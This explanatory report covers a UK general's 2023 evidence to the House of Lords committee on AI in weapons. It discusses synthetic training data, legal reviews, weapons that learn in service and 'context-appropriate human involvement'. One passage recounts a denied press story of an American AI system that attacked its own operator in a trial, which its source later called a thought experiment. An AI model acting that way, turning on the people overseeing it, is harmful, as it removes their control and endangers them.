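# Tom Copinger-Symes's evidence to the House of Lords Committee on AI in Weapon Systems

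## The inquiry, the hearing and the three witnesses

Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes of the British Army gave evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 7 September 2023. He was then Deputy Commander of UK Strategic Command, the part of the armed forces that runs much of their shared digital, cyber and intelligence work. He appeared with two colleagues from the UK Ministry of Defence (MoD), Minister for Defence Procurement James Cartlidge and Second Permanent Secretary Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second most senior civil servant. They mainly discussed autonomous weapon systems (AWS), broadly weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. The committee's transcript of the session, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), contains 26 numbered questions.

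### Why the Lords held an inquiry

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, suggested the inquiry. The House of Lords usually appoints four temporary "special inquiry" committees a session, each with about a year to study one subject. Its members submitted 20 proposals for 2023. The Liaison Committee's *New committee activity in 2023* (2022) recommended four of them, on AI in weapons, primary care, secondary schooling and horticulture.

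The timing owed much to the MoD, which had published a Defence AI Strategy in June 2022. The strategy covered everything from office work to weapons and mentioned more than 200 research and development programmes. No legislation dealt specifically with military AI. Abroad, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the UN forum that discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, had adopted eleven non-binding principles in 2019 but could not agree on how to define them. The Liaison Committee also cited a poll across 28 countries in which opposition to these weapons had risen from 56% in 2017 to 62%. It suggested that the new committee ask whether the strategy and its ethics policy were adequate safeguards, whether the existing law of war was enough, and what reform would be needed if it was not.

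The House appointed the committee on 31 January 2023, and the committee called for evidence on 6 March, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems* (2023). It had to finish by the end of November. Its chair was Lord Lisvane, a former Clerk of the House of Commons who belonged to no party, according to Drone Wars UK's *Lords Committee on AI in Weapons Systems* (2023). He had been clerk of the Commons Defence Committee for six years in the 1980s, and he told the minister that the Defence Committee's latest complaints about procurement had "an extraordinarily familiar ring".

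The committee had thirteen members, including a former Defence Secretary (Lord Browne), a former defence minister (Lord Hamilton) and a former Chief of the Defence Staff (Lord Houghton). It heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions. These figures come from *Proceed with caution* (2023) by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that had itself submitted evidence. The group fairly described the whole panel as being at the core of the British political and military establishment. That membership makes it harder to attribute the committee's eventual verdict, that the government's aspirations on military AI had not lived up to reality, to hostility towards the armed forces.

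The MoD was the last to give evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, in the thirteenth public session. Select committees usually hear the responsible minister near the end of an inquiry, when members can question the government about earlier evidence. The committee began with international lawyers, including an adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross, and then on 20 April heard from a director of the data company Palantir, among others. In PoliticsHome's *Autonomous weapons can transform the nature of warfare*, written before the final sessions, Lisvane listed AI professionals, academics, industry, and retired soldiers and civil servants among the witnesses so far.

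The peers drew on earlier evidence in their questions on 7 September. The Bishop of Coventry told Cartlidge that witnesses had consistently praised the ministry's ethical principles, then asked how they were applied. Lord Houghton, by contrast, said most of the evidence had raised obstacles to using the technology, and he invited the ministry to argue for some leeway in the rules.

### The terms

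Lisvane's own working description of autonomous weapons was systems that can detect, select and engage targets "with little or no human intervention". The words "little or no" leave room for a lot of argument. The MoD had no operational definition, and states disagree about where the line falls. One reason is that autonomy comes in degrees. The committee's summary of its findings, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), reproduces a five-step scale from the Defence AI Strategy:

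- At the bottom, a human operates the machine.
- Next, the system assists the operator.
- With "task autonomy", it carries out pre-set tasks on its own once an operator starts them.
- With "conditional autonomy", the operator selects an action and supervises while the system performs it under specified conditions.
- At the top, a "highly autonomous" system makes independent decisions within goals that humans have defined.

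Lincoln named four principles of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war. Distinction requires fighters to tell military targets from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain. Necessity limits force to what is needed for a legitimate military purpose, and humanity forbids unnecessary suffering. The ministry believed IHL could cover AI without amendment because all four principles govern how people fight, whatever weapons they use.

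An Article 36 review is a state's check on whether it could lawfully use a new weapon. It is named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Lincoln told the committee that no British weapon could enter service without one.

The ministry's ethics policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, appeared alongside the strategy in June 2022. It has five principles:

1. Human-centricity: developers and users must weigh a system's effects on people, good and bad, over its whole life.
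2. Responsibility: identifiable humans must answer for what the system does.
3. Understanding: the people who work with a system must understand it and its outputs well enough for their role.
4. Bias and harm mitigation: those in charge must look for unintended biases and harms and reduce them.
5. Reliability: the system must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", a phrase that Lincoln read out at the hearing.

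The policy also repeated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It required weapons that use AI to identify and attack targets to have "context-appropriate human involvement", a standard that came up repeatedly on 7 September. Under this standard, people exercise judgement over a system throughout its life, in ways that vary with its use and setting. The government said in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) that this involvement occurs at the many points where qualified people "influence, direct or limit" what a system does, from design through to use. Campaigners had complained in 2022 that the policy did not explain how anyone would decide what a given context required.

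Many states and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate involvement". Meaningful human control means that a person has enough influence over a weapon's use to direct it and answer for it. By 2024 the government was using both phrases, and described context-appropriate involvement as its way of ensuring meaningful control.

### The witnesses

Copinger-Symes joined the Army in 1992, served in Iraq and commanded an infantry battalion in Afghanistan. His later posts were more relevant to his evidence. He led the 1st Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Brigade from 2014 and became Director of Military Digitisation in 2019. He was Deputy Commander of Strategic Command from May 2022 until November 2025 and retired from the Army in May 2026.

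Copinger-Symes said Strategic Command held "many, not all" of the key elements of defence's approach to AI. Lincoln said the command included the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, which checked that AI work across defence was coherent, and would also include a new head of profession for AI skills. Policy came from the ministry's head office. Copinger-Symes was therefore well placed to describe how the forces obtained data, tested equipment and trained people, but had less reason to speak about treaties.

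Lincoln had overall responsibility to ministers for carrying out the strategy to bring AI into defence. He also chaired the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, a group of internal and outside experts who advise the MoD on AI ethics. Neither he nor the minister presented his holding both roles as awkward.

Cartlidge, a Conservative MP who later became Shadow Defence Secretary, was the senior witness. The House of Lords' *Lords Committee to hear from Defence Minister on procurement, use and regulation*, published the day before the hearing, named only him and said he would give evidence on the government's policies. Lisvane told the two officials to come in whenever they liked, "under the guidance of the Minister, obviously". Officials before a select committee normally speak for their ministers, so Copinger-Symes's answers are good evidence of the department's position but much weaker evidence of his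 private opinion.

Cartlidge kept to that position when Lord Houghton asked what the committee should recommend, replying that it was not a minister's role to suggest recommendations. Lisvane answered that committees do find it helpful to hear, however subtly, "which doors might be ajar". Copinger-Symes sometimes spoke more freely. He volunteered that the forces were "probably not there yet" on checking weapons that learn in the field. This admission carries extra weight because he was speaking for his department and had little to gain from making it.

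### Who answered what

The session opened with procurement. Lincoln said that a new commercial process had cut the average time to reach a contract from about 240 days to 120, and that the ministry aimed to take no more than three years over software. Baroness Doocey then asked about pay. Lincoln conceded that, even with a supplement of about 10% for data and digital staff, the MoD might offer half a private-sector salary or less. He had no figures on how many specialists were leaving. Copinger-Symes said that many would probably go after five or seven years and that this did not matter, because their skills would still serve the country elsewhere. That is a reasonable view of the national interest, but the ministry still needs experienced people to judge what suppliers are selling it. The committee was not reassured about procurement, and the House of Lords' *Government warned to proceed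 with caution in development and use of AI* includes the committee's warning that the procurement system might need "revolutionary change".

After that, the three witnesses divided the questions roughly as follows. Synthetic data, in the first row, means artificial examples used to train or test an AI system when real ones are scarce.

| Matter | Questions | Main witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, including synthetic data | 170–171, 174 | Copinger-Symes, with Lincoln |
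| AI systems in development, and defences against AWS | 172, 175 | Copinger-Symes |
| Accidents and incidents | 173 | Lincoln, Copinger-Symes |
| Training of operators and commanders | 176, 182 | Copinger-Symes, Lincoln |
| Article 36 reviews | 173, 176, 179 | Lincoln |
| Remote warfare | 180 | Copinger-Symes |
| Hostile non-state groups | 185 | Copinger-Symes, Cartlidge |
| Human involvement | 176–178, 189 | Cartlidge, Lincoln |
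| Treaty policy | 181, 184 | Cartlidge |
| Definition of AWS | 184 | Cartlidge, Lincoln |
| Ethical principles and the ethics panel | 186–188 | Lincoln, Cartlidge |

Copinger-Symes never used the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", even when he answered a question that contained it, and he did not speak on how to define an autonomous weapon. The ministry's positions on both matters come from Cartlidge and Lincoln. Copinger-Symes said nothing after question 185.

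The questioning was also uneven, because Lord Browne, the peer who cared most about the definition, was not there to press the witnesses on it. Before the committee reached that question, Lisvane apologised for the absence of Browne and Lord Houghton, which was due to a debate on the armed forces in the Chamber. Browne later devoted his speech on the committee's report to the definition.

### The documents

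- 6 September 2023: Cartlidge wrote to the committee the day before the hearing. Lisvane took the letter as the minister's opening statement, so the session went straight to questions.
- 7 September 2023: the hearing. Parliament labels the transcript "corrected", yet it still carries a notice that neither members nor witnesses have had the opportunity to correct the record. Its exact wording deserves some caution. At one point it has Lincoln promising compliance with "IHR", presumably IHL.
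- November 2023: the follow-up letters. The witnesses had promised to write about staff retention, the steps and length of Article 36 reviews, the work of the ethics panel and NATO's definition of "autonomous", among other things. Cartlidge (2023), in *Letter from James Cartlidge MP Minister of State for Defence Procurement*, followed up the session in a file dated 13 November, more than nine weeks after the hearing. In a second letter of the same date, Cartlidge replied to further questions. Parliament released both on 16 November. The inquiry's closing date was 23 November, according to UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* (2023), which left the committee little time to test the answers. An annex followed on 28 November: part of JSP 398, one of the Joint Service Publications (JSPs) that give rules and guidance to the whole of defence.
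- 1 December 2023: the committee's report, *Proceed with Caution* (HL Paper 16). Its recommendations do not bind the government, which had two months to reply.
- February 2024: the government's response, a Command Paper (CP 1023) that the Defence Secretary presented to Parliament. The committee published it on 21 February, nearly three weeks after the two months had run out. It is a considered statement of government policy, and where it differs from an answer given aloud in September it is the better guide. In it the government also mentioned closed briefings to the committee, so the peers knew more than the public record contains.
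- 19 April 2024: the House of Lords debated the report. In Hansard (2024), the official record of Parliament, Lisvane gives the response "Two cheers so far". The motion asked the House only to "take note" of the report, so the debate committed the government to nothing. A later inquiry in the UK Parliament into AI in defence chose not to go over the same ground.

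## Training data, testing and legal review

Lord Mitchell began the questions about data by asking how the MoD made sure its AI systems learned from unbiased, representative examples. Cartlidge said the ministry had used synthetic data in a few limited cases, and Lincoln explained that military examples could be scarcer than commercial ones. Copinger-Symes then gave an example of the problem.

### The tank example

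Copinger-Symes told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that anyone training a system to recognise cats can use pictures from the whole internet, but for enemy tanks the MoD has only its own pictures, which come from places where British forces have operated or intelligence staff have been looking. If most of the pictures show tanks against dark-green European countryside, the system may miss tanks in desert, jungle or snow. His remedy was to create artificial pictures with the missing backgrounds and add them to the training set. The government's explainer *AI insights synthetic data* describes the same problem with extreme weather and rare illnesses, where common cases far outnumber the few that matter.

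Suppose, for example, that the ministry trains a recogniser on 10,000 real pictures of tanks, 8,000 of them with European backgrounds. It then adds 22,000 synthetic pictures, so that each of four backgrounds has 8,000.

| Background | Share of real training images | Tanks detected before adding synthetic images | Afterwards, in a test on synthetic images | Afterwards, in a test on real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
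| European | 80% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Desert | 10% | 60% | 93% | 78% |
| Jungle | 6% | 50% | 92% | 70% |
| Arctic | 4% | 40% | 94% | 66% |

If the first test uses the same mix of backgrounds as the training set, the original system detects 86.6% of tanks overall (0.80 × 95 + 0.10 × 60 + 0.06 × 50 + 0.04 × 40), but only 40% of those in the Arctic. Adding synthetic pictures raises Arctic detection to 66%. However, if the developer tests the new system only on more synthetic pictures, a commander would expect it to miss 6 Arctic tanks in every 100, when it would actually miss 34.

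This can happen because a model may learn quirks found only in the synthetic images. *Synthetic Data for AI* (2026), a white paper from the defence supplier Thales, covers experiments on mixing real and synthetic images. According to techUK (2026), the technology industry's trade body, the researchers varied the mix in training and compared results on real and synthetic test sets. They found that synthetic images typically had a much lower "spectral centroid", which roughly means less fine detail relative to broad shapes. Images that look alike to a person can therefore be quite different to a model. If developers made synthetic images of tanks in the desert but none of empty desert, a model could score well just by detecting which images were synthetic.

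The ministry would want synthetic Arctic pictures because real ones are scarce, but that scarcity also weakens the test. With only 100 real pictures to test on, 66 detections would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from the high fifties to the mid-seventies per cent. The table also counts only missed tanks, so a system that found every tank but also called every lorry a tank would score 100%. Lincoln touched on this problem when he said that the ministry could also use commercial data on civilian vehicles to help a system tell them apart from tanks.

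Lisvane raised the disguised targets seen in Ukraine. Copinger-Symes thought synthetic data would help with these too. He said that three years earlier people would have had to assemble such datasets by hand, whereas generative AI could now show a tank in many landscapes and under many kinds of camouflage. He admitted that he had not tried this himself. He was probably right that generative AI could produce more images faster, but the enemy chooses the camouflage and can change it after learning what fools the system.

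### Bias

Lord Browne returned to the subject to give Copinger-Symes a chance to correct a possible misunderstanding. Browne argued that synthetic data could not cure bias, because the people who make it bring their own biases. Generative AI might make the bias worse, since its own training data could be biased. For instance, an image generator trained on few pictures of tanks in snow may get all its snowy tanks wrong in the same way.

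Copinger-Symes agreed, saying that "eliminating bias absolutely is impossible" and that the forces could control only for "the biases we know about". He was right, and this limits what the tank example can prove. Background is an easy bias to fix because somebody has already thought of it. The main way to find biases nobody has thought of is to test on fresh real images from many places.

He also wanted to distinguish this kind of bias, in which a system is skewed towards one tank in one environment, from the kind people discuss in civilian life. The distinction is less clear than he suggested, because a recogniser trained on few examples of the vehicles local civilians drive could mistake them for military ones, and the bias would then affect people.

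The committee concluded in December 2023 that real-world data for training autonomous weapon systems was limited in quantity and quality, and that outside suppliers might not let the Ministry of Defence inspect their training data. It recommended data-sharing agreements with allies, continuous audit of datasets and, where appropriate, independent certification. The ministry readily accepted the data-sharing recommendation, which Lincoln had already proposed at the hearing, and said it was pursuing partnerships through AUKUS (the pact with Australia and the United States), NATO and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It promised tools to help skilled staff check datasets, including those from outside developers. It said only that teams would "examine options" for contracts requiring suppliers to disclose the model, the data and the training method, and it made no commitment to independent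 certification.

The ministry had made some progress by the following spring. The House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2024) is the transcript of a hearing on 19 March, at which the same three witnesses answered complaints that developers could not get access to defence data. Lincoln said the ministry was now providing more than 60 datasets, about a petabyte in all, and had just begun doing so at higher security classifications. Copinger-Symes described a second use for synthetic data: if the artificial images are not secret, a firm can train its model outside the ministry's secret systems and bring it inside later. That would help small companies that cannot afford secure premises. But such a model might not be run on real secret images until it reaches the ministry, which would then have to do the most important testing itself.

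### Systems in use, and the comparison with people

Lord Triesman asked which AI systems the MoD used in targeting, and whether it compared them with systems that did not use AI. Copinger-Symes said there were several, particularly for recognition, but they were mostly still in research and development. The exception he gave was a non-weapon application during the 2023 evacuation from Sudan, when the forces worked with industry to use commercial tools that found gatherings of civilians and safe places to move people to. Cartlidge added two development projects: Spotter, which recognises images, and an attempt to improve the Wheelbarrow, a robot for work in dangerous areas.

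In March 2024 Lincoln told the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee that "significant work" was under way on detecting objects in satellite images, and that autonomous vessels were helping to hunt mines around Bahrain. Copinger-Symes expected AI to have its earliest impact in sifting intelligence data. On weapons, he used the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", which he had avoided in the Lords. He said people should be involved close to any decision to kill.

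Copinger-Symes told the Lords that the ministry was comparing its new systems with existing methods, for value for money as well as for safety and responsibility. His example of an existing method was "10 imagery analysts looking at the same thing". He gave no results, which is understandable for unfinished programmes, but it means the claim that the new systems perform better has not been tested in public. A fair trial would also have to compare the kinds of mistake each makes, because copies of one model will all miss the same things, while analysts will often miss different ones.

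The committee thought AI could make weapons faster and more accurate and might reduce casualties. It wanted the government to be realistic, and to benchmark autonomous weapon systems against the performance and fallibility of human-operated ones. The Ministry of Defence replied that it would study where AI could outperform a person at a task, but that its priority was to get the best from people and machines working together. It would therefore also measure the effect on workload, staffing and training. This approach is sensible if people will work alongside the system, but it is a weaker test for a weapon that acts faster than its operator can follow, because the machine's own error rate matters most there.

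Triesman had also asked about defences against other countries' AWS, and Lisvane had to repeat the question before anyone answered it. Copinger-Symes said the forces were working on such defences and that existing defensive systems would help. The committee concluded that not enough was being done.

### After a failure

Lord Hamilton had read in the papers that an American AI system had blown up its operator in a trial, and then itself. He noted that the Americans had denied it, and asked what the MoD would do if this happened on one of its own simulators. It was a good question even though the US Air Force said no such simulation had taken place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the officer whose conference talk had started the story, said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

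Cartlidge declined to discuss hypotheticals. Lincoln said the ministry would treat AI like any other new technology. It would run trials, carry out safety and legal reviews, and prepare a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Copinger-Symes said the forces would hold a serious incident review or a service inquiry, and would stop using all similar systems until they had "bottomed-out what the issue was". They would then apply the lessons before trusting the equipment again. He said soldiers, sailors and aviators will not use equipment they do not trust.

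Grounding a fleet is a familiar and sound precaution, but it is harder to tell which AI systems are "similar". The same recognition model might run on a drone, a vehicle and an analyst's computer, and two different models might share the same faulty training data. The ministry would need good records of each system's models and training data to know which ones to switch off.

Lord Clement-Jones was surprised to hear that the ministry treated AI like other technologies, given how much it had emphasised its AI ethics. Cartlidge accepted that AI weapons raised specific issues, and Lincoln said he had meant only that some checks stayed constant. Copinger-Symes later described the balance better than either of them, saying that the forces had seen much of this before but constantly needed to check whether their processes were good enough.

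### Weapons that learn

The Bishop of Coventry asked what training operators would get for weapons that learn while deployed, since their behaviour can change in use. Lincoln said that the UK was not in that position, but that if machine learning ever led a weapon to do "something substantially different", the ministry would have to put it through Article 36 review again. Copinger-Symes agreed that it would go through "exactly the same cycle" to check that it was safe and responsible.

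The rule is clear, but applying it depends on someone noticing the change and judging it substantial. A weapon that learns may change a little each day, with no single change large enough to cause alarm. It might also behave normally until it encounters an unusual target. Sending every altered version back to Britain would be safest, but would remove most of the military benefit of learning in the field.

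Copinger-Symes recognised the problem and said that reviews of conventional weapons had tended to happen before deployment. The ministry was therefore looking at how to adapt its processes and make checks in the field, but he admitted that the forces were "probably not there yet" on this. The safeguard he and Lincoln had just described therefore did not yet fully work for the weapons that would need it most.

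Lord Houghton later reported that some technical witnesses thought it would be impossible to simulate everything such systems might do. The committee agreed that testing AWS against every possible scenario might be impossible. It asked the government to develop standards for testing them, covering data quality, human-machine interaction, transparency and resilience. In reply, the Ministry of Defence said it would review its testing standards and update them as necessary. It also accepted that a new operating environment might require retraining and therefore retesting. This applies even to a model that never learns in use, because the same recogniser in the tank example could be good enough in only one of the two countries, Germany or Norway.

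### Article 36 reviews in practice

Serving military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre in Shrivenham carry out the legal reviews, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). They check whether a weapon would be lawful and whether it can function properly for its designed purpose, so test results are part of the legal judgement.

The Bishop asked how long a review takes. Lincoln said it varied from case to case, but neither he nor Copinger-Symes could give a figure. Officials then passed Cartlidge a note, and he told the committee that he was not sure the ministry had a database of average times. He said an urgent review could be very quick, while one for a complex weapon could take far longer. The length of a review matters a good deal for learning systems. If a review took three months and a weapon changed every week, keeping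 the promise to send it back for review would effectively ban it from learning in service.

Lord Browne asked whether a "black box", a system that even its builders do not understand, could pass review. Lincoln replied that people needed to understand how systems operated and the "safe and repeatable steps" they would take, and that a weapon had to be demonstrably reliable, but he did not say yes or no. Understanding a system and showing that it is reliable are different standards. Most modern neural networks would struggle to pass if reviewers had to explain their internal workings, but a black box might pass if it only had to behave consistently in tests. The value of the review would then depend on how well the tests matched the battlefield. The committee needed to know which standard applied, but nobody pressed him on it.

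Browne also asked when the ministry would resume publishing the outcomes of reviews, as he said it once had and the Americans still did. Cartlidge answered that publication was subject to national security. Some secrecy is unavoidable here, but it means outsiders must rely on the ministry's description of its own process.

Lisvane asked for a written account of the steps, illustrated with real cases, and Cartlidge said he would try to provide one. Cartlidge later sent a follow-up letter, but the committee's report still asked the government to show Parliament that it had an effective review system for AI weapons, particularly those that keep learning, with thresholds for triggering a new review.

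In its response of February 2024, the Ministry of Defence gave no thresholds, durations or examples. It said that reviews were not simple "review and release" events, and that a fresh one would be appropriate if an update caused "material changes" to a weapon. It recognised that learning systems posed particular challenges and said that its process would need to be "adaptable". Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) took this as an acknowledgement that the process would have to be adapted, which slightly overstates the wording. The response confirmed what Copinger-Symes had said in oral evidence five months earlier.

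### The rules since 2024

The government had also promised a JSP on dependable AI in early 2024. The Ministry of Defence had issued it internally by May, according to its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), and published the first part in November as *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The ministry calls this its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

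JSP 936 requires the ministry's AI to comply with national and international law and to follow the five ethical principles, according to the summary in AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The document also covers quality, safety, security and assurance. Its guidance includes questions for people checking a system and a template for a "model card", a standard record of a model's purpose, data and performance. Such a card could show that four-fifths of the tanks in the training data were European. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not generally available to the public, according to Military Ethics' *Supporting Resources*.

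The directive also requires teams to monitor a system's performance "at an appropriate rate", as CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out. The American think tank explains that a model's accuracy drifts as its surroundings change and adversaries adapt, so a system that tested well can fail six months into use. Such monitoring partly provides the checks in the field that Copinger-Symes had described as unfinished. However, the word "appropriate" leaves the people running each project wide discretion, and knowing that a weapon has changed does not settle whether it needs another legal review. It is unclear whether the ministry has since set a threshold for that decision.

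According to the law firm Burges Salmon, newer guidance for defence suppliers treats assurance as a repeating cycle and calls for "system cards" that cover the whole system as well as the model inside it. Urgent purchases remain a harder case. The ethics panel's minutes of May 2024 record a discussion of how the process for urgent military requirements might need to change for AI. Cartlidge had said a legal review could be very quick for such purchases, which would also leave the least time to collect real images of tanks in the snow.

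## Human involvement, training and accountability

Testing and legal review mostly happen before a weapon enters service. The Bishop of Coventry also asked how people and machines would work together afterwards. In response, Cartlidge raised "context-appropriate human involvement", which he called probably one of the most important phrases the committee would discuss, and used a naval gun as an example to explain it.

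### The Phalanx gun

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that Royal Navy ships use as a last defence against incoming missiles. In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Cartlidge said it was arguably autonomous for part of its use. People program it in advance with strict limits on the type of target it may engage. A commanding officer switches it on after seeing a threat and judging that the gun is the right response. It then fires at whatever fits those limits, without anyone approving each shot. Cartlidge said the officer's decision anchored the gun in international law and kept it from being fully autonomous.

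Lincoln extended this to the whole life of a system. He said people were involved when they set policy, did the research, designed the weapon, assessed its risks and wrote the rules of engagement (orders on when the military may use force), as well as when they turned it on. Cartlidge applied the same reasoning to anti-tank mines. Nobody controls a mine when a vehicle sets it off, but people designed it for a specific purpose. Lincoln added that British forces put up signs around minefields.

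Lord Fairfax asked whether a single human command would meet the standard if 100,000 small drones attacked Britain and one person released a defensive swarm whose drones then decided for themselves how to fight. Cartlidge said this would arguably be lawful if the limits were tight and the swarm was not fully autonomous. Fairfax replied that his drones were fully autonomous once released, and that this was his "exam question". Lincoln went back to the life cycle and then to the Patriot missile system in Ukraine, which has to work faster than a person can.

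Fairfax never got a yes or no answer. The witnesses had some reason not to give one, since the answer might depend on whether the swarms met over the open sea or over London, where a defensive drone could hit a passenger aircraft. But Fairfax had chosen a fairly easy case, with machines fighting machines, and a commander would need to know the answer before the attack began.

### Control over a particular attack

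For Phalanx, decisions made in advance do give people a good deal of control. The gun protects one ship at short range, usually over water, so programming its limits and having the captain decide to switch it on is close to choosing the target. Some campaigners accept this. Lord Hamilton recalled in Hansard that witnesses from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, had told the committee that their case did not apply to Phalanx. Human Rights Watch (2025), which co-founded the coalition, agreed that absolute human control was unnecessary. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, also thought milder forms of control might be enough for certain defensive weapons, but found it deeply problematic to leave a weapon unrestrained after launch if civilians were nearby.

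How much control people have in advance depends on how much they can foresee. Earl Attlee gave the Lords an example in April 2024. A drone finds an enemy armoured unit with its vehicles parked close together in the open, without camouflage, and its soldiers sitting around campfires a few hundred metres away. An officer who had read that enemy morale was collapsing would see that the unit had given up. A drone might detect only a large group of armoured vehicles. Its designers could train it to recognise a white flag, but they could not list every way a beaten unit might behave.

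A commander can reduce this problem by limiting the drone to a smaller area, or to an hour instead of a week. Such limits give the commander real control, and they support the ministry's view that the right kind of human involvement varies. But they would not have saved the soldiers at the campfires if the soldiers were inside the area during that hour. Attlee also pointed out that a human check just before the attack needs a working radio link, which the enemy will try to jam. He thought a country fighting for survival would then have to let its drones choose their own targets.

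A person who approves each attack does not necessarily control it, either. Roff and Moyes (2016) argued in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* that someone who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really exercising control. Baroness Hodgson cited reports that Israeli forces in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target identified by their Lavender system. At that rate, one person could approve 180 targets an hour. The ministry was right that counting human decisions is a poor test, but it still needed to explain which decisions were good enough.

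### Training, and fighting from home

The Bishop asked what training the MoD gave people who would work with autonomous weapons. Copinger-Symes began by saying that the forces already train individuals, then individuals with their equipment, then larger and larger groups. He called this "normal business", but said the forces had to keep watching for where AI changed it. He did not describe any course for operators of autonomous weapons, and Lincoln said only that people would be trained on their systems and confident in using them.

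Copinger-Symes noted that most commanders did not grow up with AI. About every six weeks, the most senior military and civilian leaders in defence met technologists, companies and the ministry's own scientists to discuss how to lead in a digital age. He said it had been quite difficult to tell the heads of the armed forces and the ministry that their most senior leaders needed to learn, and he was impressed that they agreed. These sessions may help leaders ask suppliers better questions, but a captain who switches on a gun needs to know how that gun can fail.

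Legal training starts on a soldier's first day. Copinger-Symes said the law of armed conflict was the one lesson that a junior officer could not delegate. Soldiers need this training to apply the rules to any weapon, but it does not prevent automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An operator might know that she must not attack civilians and still believe a screen that labels a civilian lorry as military.

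The committee recommended that operators learn enough about a system and its limits to override it when necessary. The Ministry of Defence agreed, adding that operators would not need a software engineer's knowledge. It said it would explore licences and regular re-certification for military AI operators, an idea already in its 2022 strategy. According to the ministry's minutes for May 2024, members of the AI Ethics Advisory Panel thought commanders would need more than "a basic training package". They also suggested that manufacturers build in a dial so that users could adjust how much human involvement a system required.

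The Ministry of Defence must recruit and keep people who understand these systems. Copinger-Symes said that it could never compete on money and that people stayed for the mission, "because it is awesome". Lincoln estimated that it paid half the private-sector salary or less. The committee put the figure at "around 50 percent" in its report and said that this could not be allowed to continue. The ministry replied that it might not be able to compete directly on pay, but would explore more flexible allowances and appoint someone to lead on AI skills.

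Lord Grocott asked about people who kill from a distance, such as someone who goes to work in Britain and destroys a building 3,000 or 4,000 miles away. Copinger-Symes said the issue was remoteness and had "nothing to do with autonomy per se". He said the Army had traditionally assigned chaplains to units that went overseas, but people could now be under very great stress while working in Britain, in cyber operations as well as in strikes, and then go home to their families at night. He wanted to give them the pastoral care, comradeship and leadership that the forces had long given to troops abroad. Asked what Britain had learned from its allies about this, he could not point to anything specific.

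His answer was humane, and he was right to separate distance from autonomy, since a pilot flying a drone from a base in England may control every shot. But Grocott had also asked about responsibility, which autonomy complicates more than distance alone does, because someone who releases an autonomous weapon may be asleep when it attacks.

### Lord Houghton's objection

Lord Houghton worried that the country would "run scared" of the technology. He argued that AI weapons would bring the greatest benefit when forces used them at the greatest risk, and that many opponents would not care about the rules. He accepted that the ministry needed a public position on ethics and law, but asked whether the committee could recommend some leeway.

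Cartlidge said the government had to keep ahead of its adversaries while obeying international law. Lincoln pointed out that the law already takes account of military necessity. Copinger-Symes put it more strongly, saying that "international humanitarian law does not ask us to lose" and that winning had to be part of the legal framework.

The first half is right. IHL is based on the assumption that armies are trying to defeat each other, and it allows them to use lethal force to do so. The second half needs more care, because the law doesn't guarantee that either side can win. Proportionality can forbid even a useful attack, and a country must follow the law even if its enemy ignores it.

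It also answers only part of Houghton's question. He was worried about ethical rules and technical uncertainty as well as the law. For example, the ministry might hold back a lawful weapon because testers could not predict everything it would do. Copinger-Symes's answer was to learn faster. He said that troops hold a debrief after every mission and change what they do next time, and he wanted the same approach of "failing fast" in procurement at home. This makes sense for software and for trials, where a failure may only destroy a drone. It helps less in deciding how much uncertainty to accept in a weapon that is about to attack people, because a failure then might kill a civilian.

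Houghton seemed partly reassured by April 2024. He told the House of Lords that the committee had come to see how well the armed forces of "more civilised societies" already regulated lethal force. But he still asked the government not to let undue caution hold back progress. He had first declared advisory roles with three companies interested in defence AI.

### From involvement to control

In its February 2024 response, the Ministry of Defence reprinted the committee's numbered conclusions above its replies. The conclusions on human control and accountability were as follows.

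| Conclusion | What the committee said | What the ministry replied |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Context-appropriate human control is hard to define. It depends on the system's complexity and transparency, the operator's training, and when, where and for how long forces use it. | Context affects the type and timing of human involvement. A battle at sea might justify more autonomy than one in a city. |
| 11 | The government must build in human control at every stage, particularly for selecting and attacking targets. | It will ensure meaningful human control through context-appropriate human involvement. |
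| 12 | Operators need training in the technology, the law and their own power to override. | Agreed, with the qualification about engineers. |
| 20, 21 | Witnesses doubted that AI targeting could comply with IHL. The government must demonstrate enough human control. | Controls before, during and after use will ensure this. |
| 23, 24 | Accountability cannot pass to machines. Meaningful human control must allow people to assign it clearly. | "Entirely" agreed. Existing systems of accountability will cover new technology. |

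The 2022 policy required human "involvement", and Cartlidge and Lincoln mostly used that word too, but the committee changed it to "control". In conclusion 11 it noted the ministry's definition and then asked for control, and in conclusion 20 it even credited the government with accepting that there must be "context-appropriate" human control. The change matters because people can be involved in something without controlling it. For example, someone who writes a training manual is involved, in the ministry's sense, in every attack its readers carry out.

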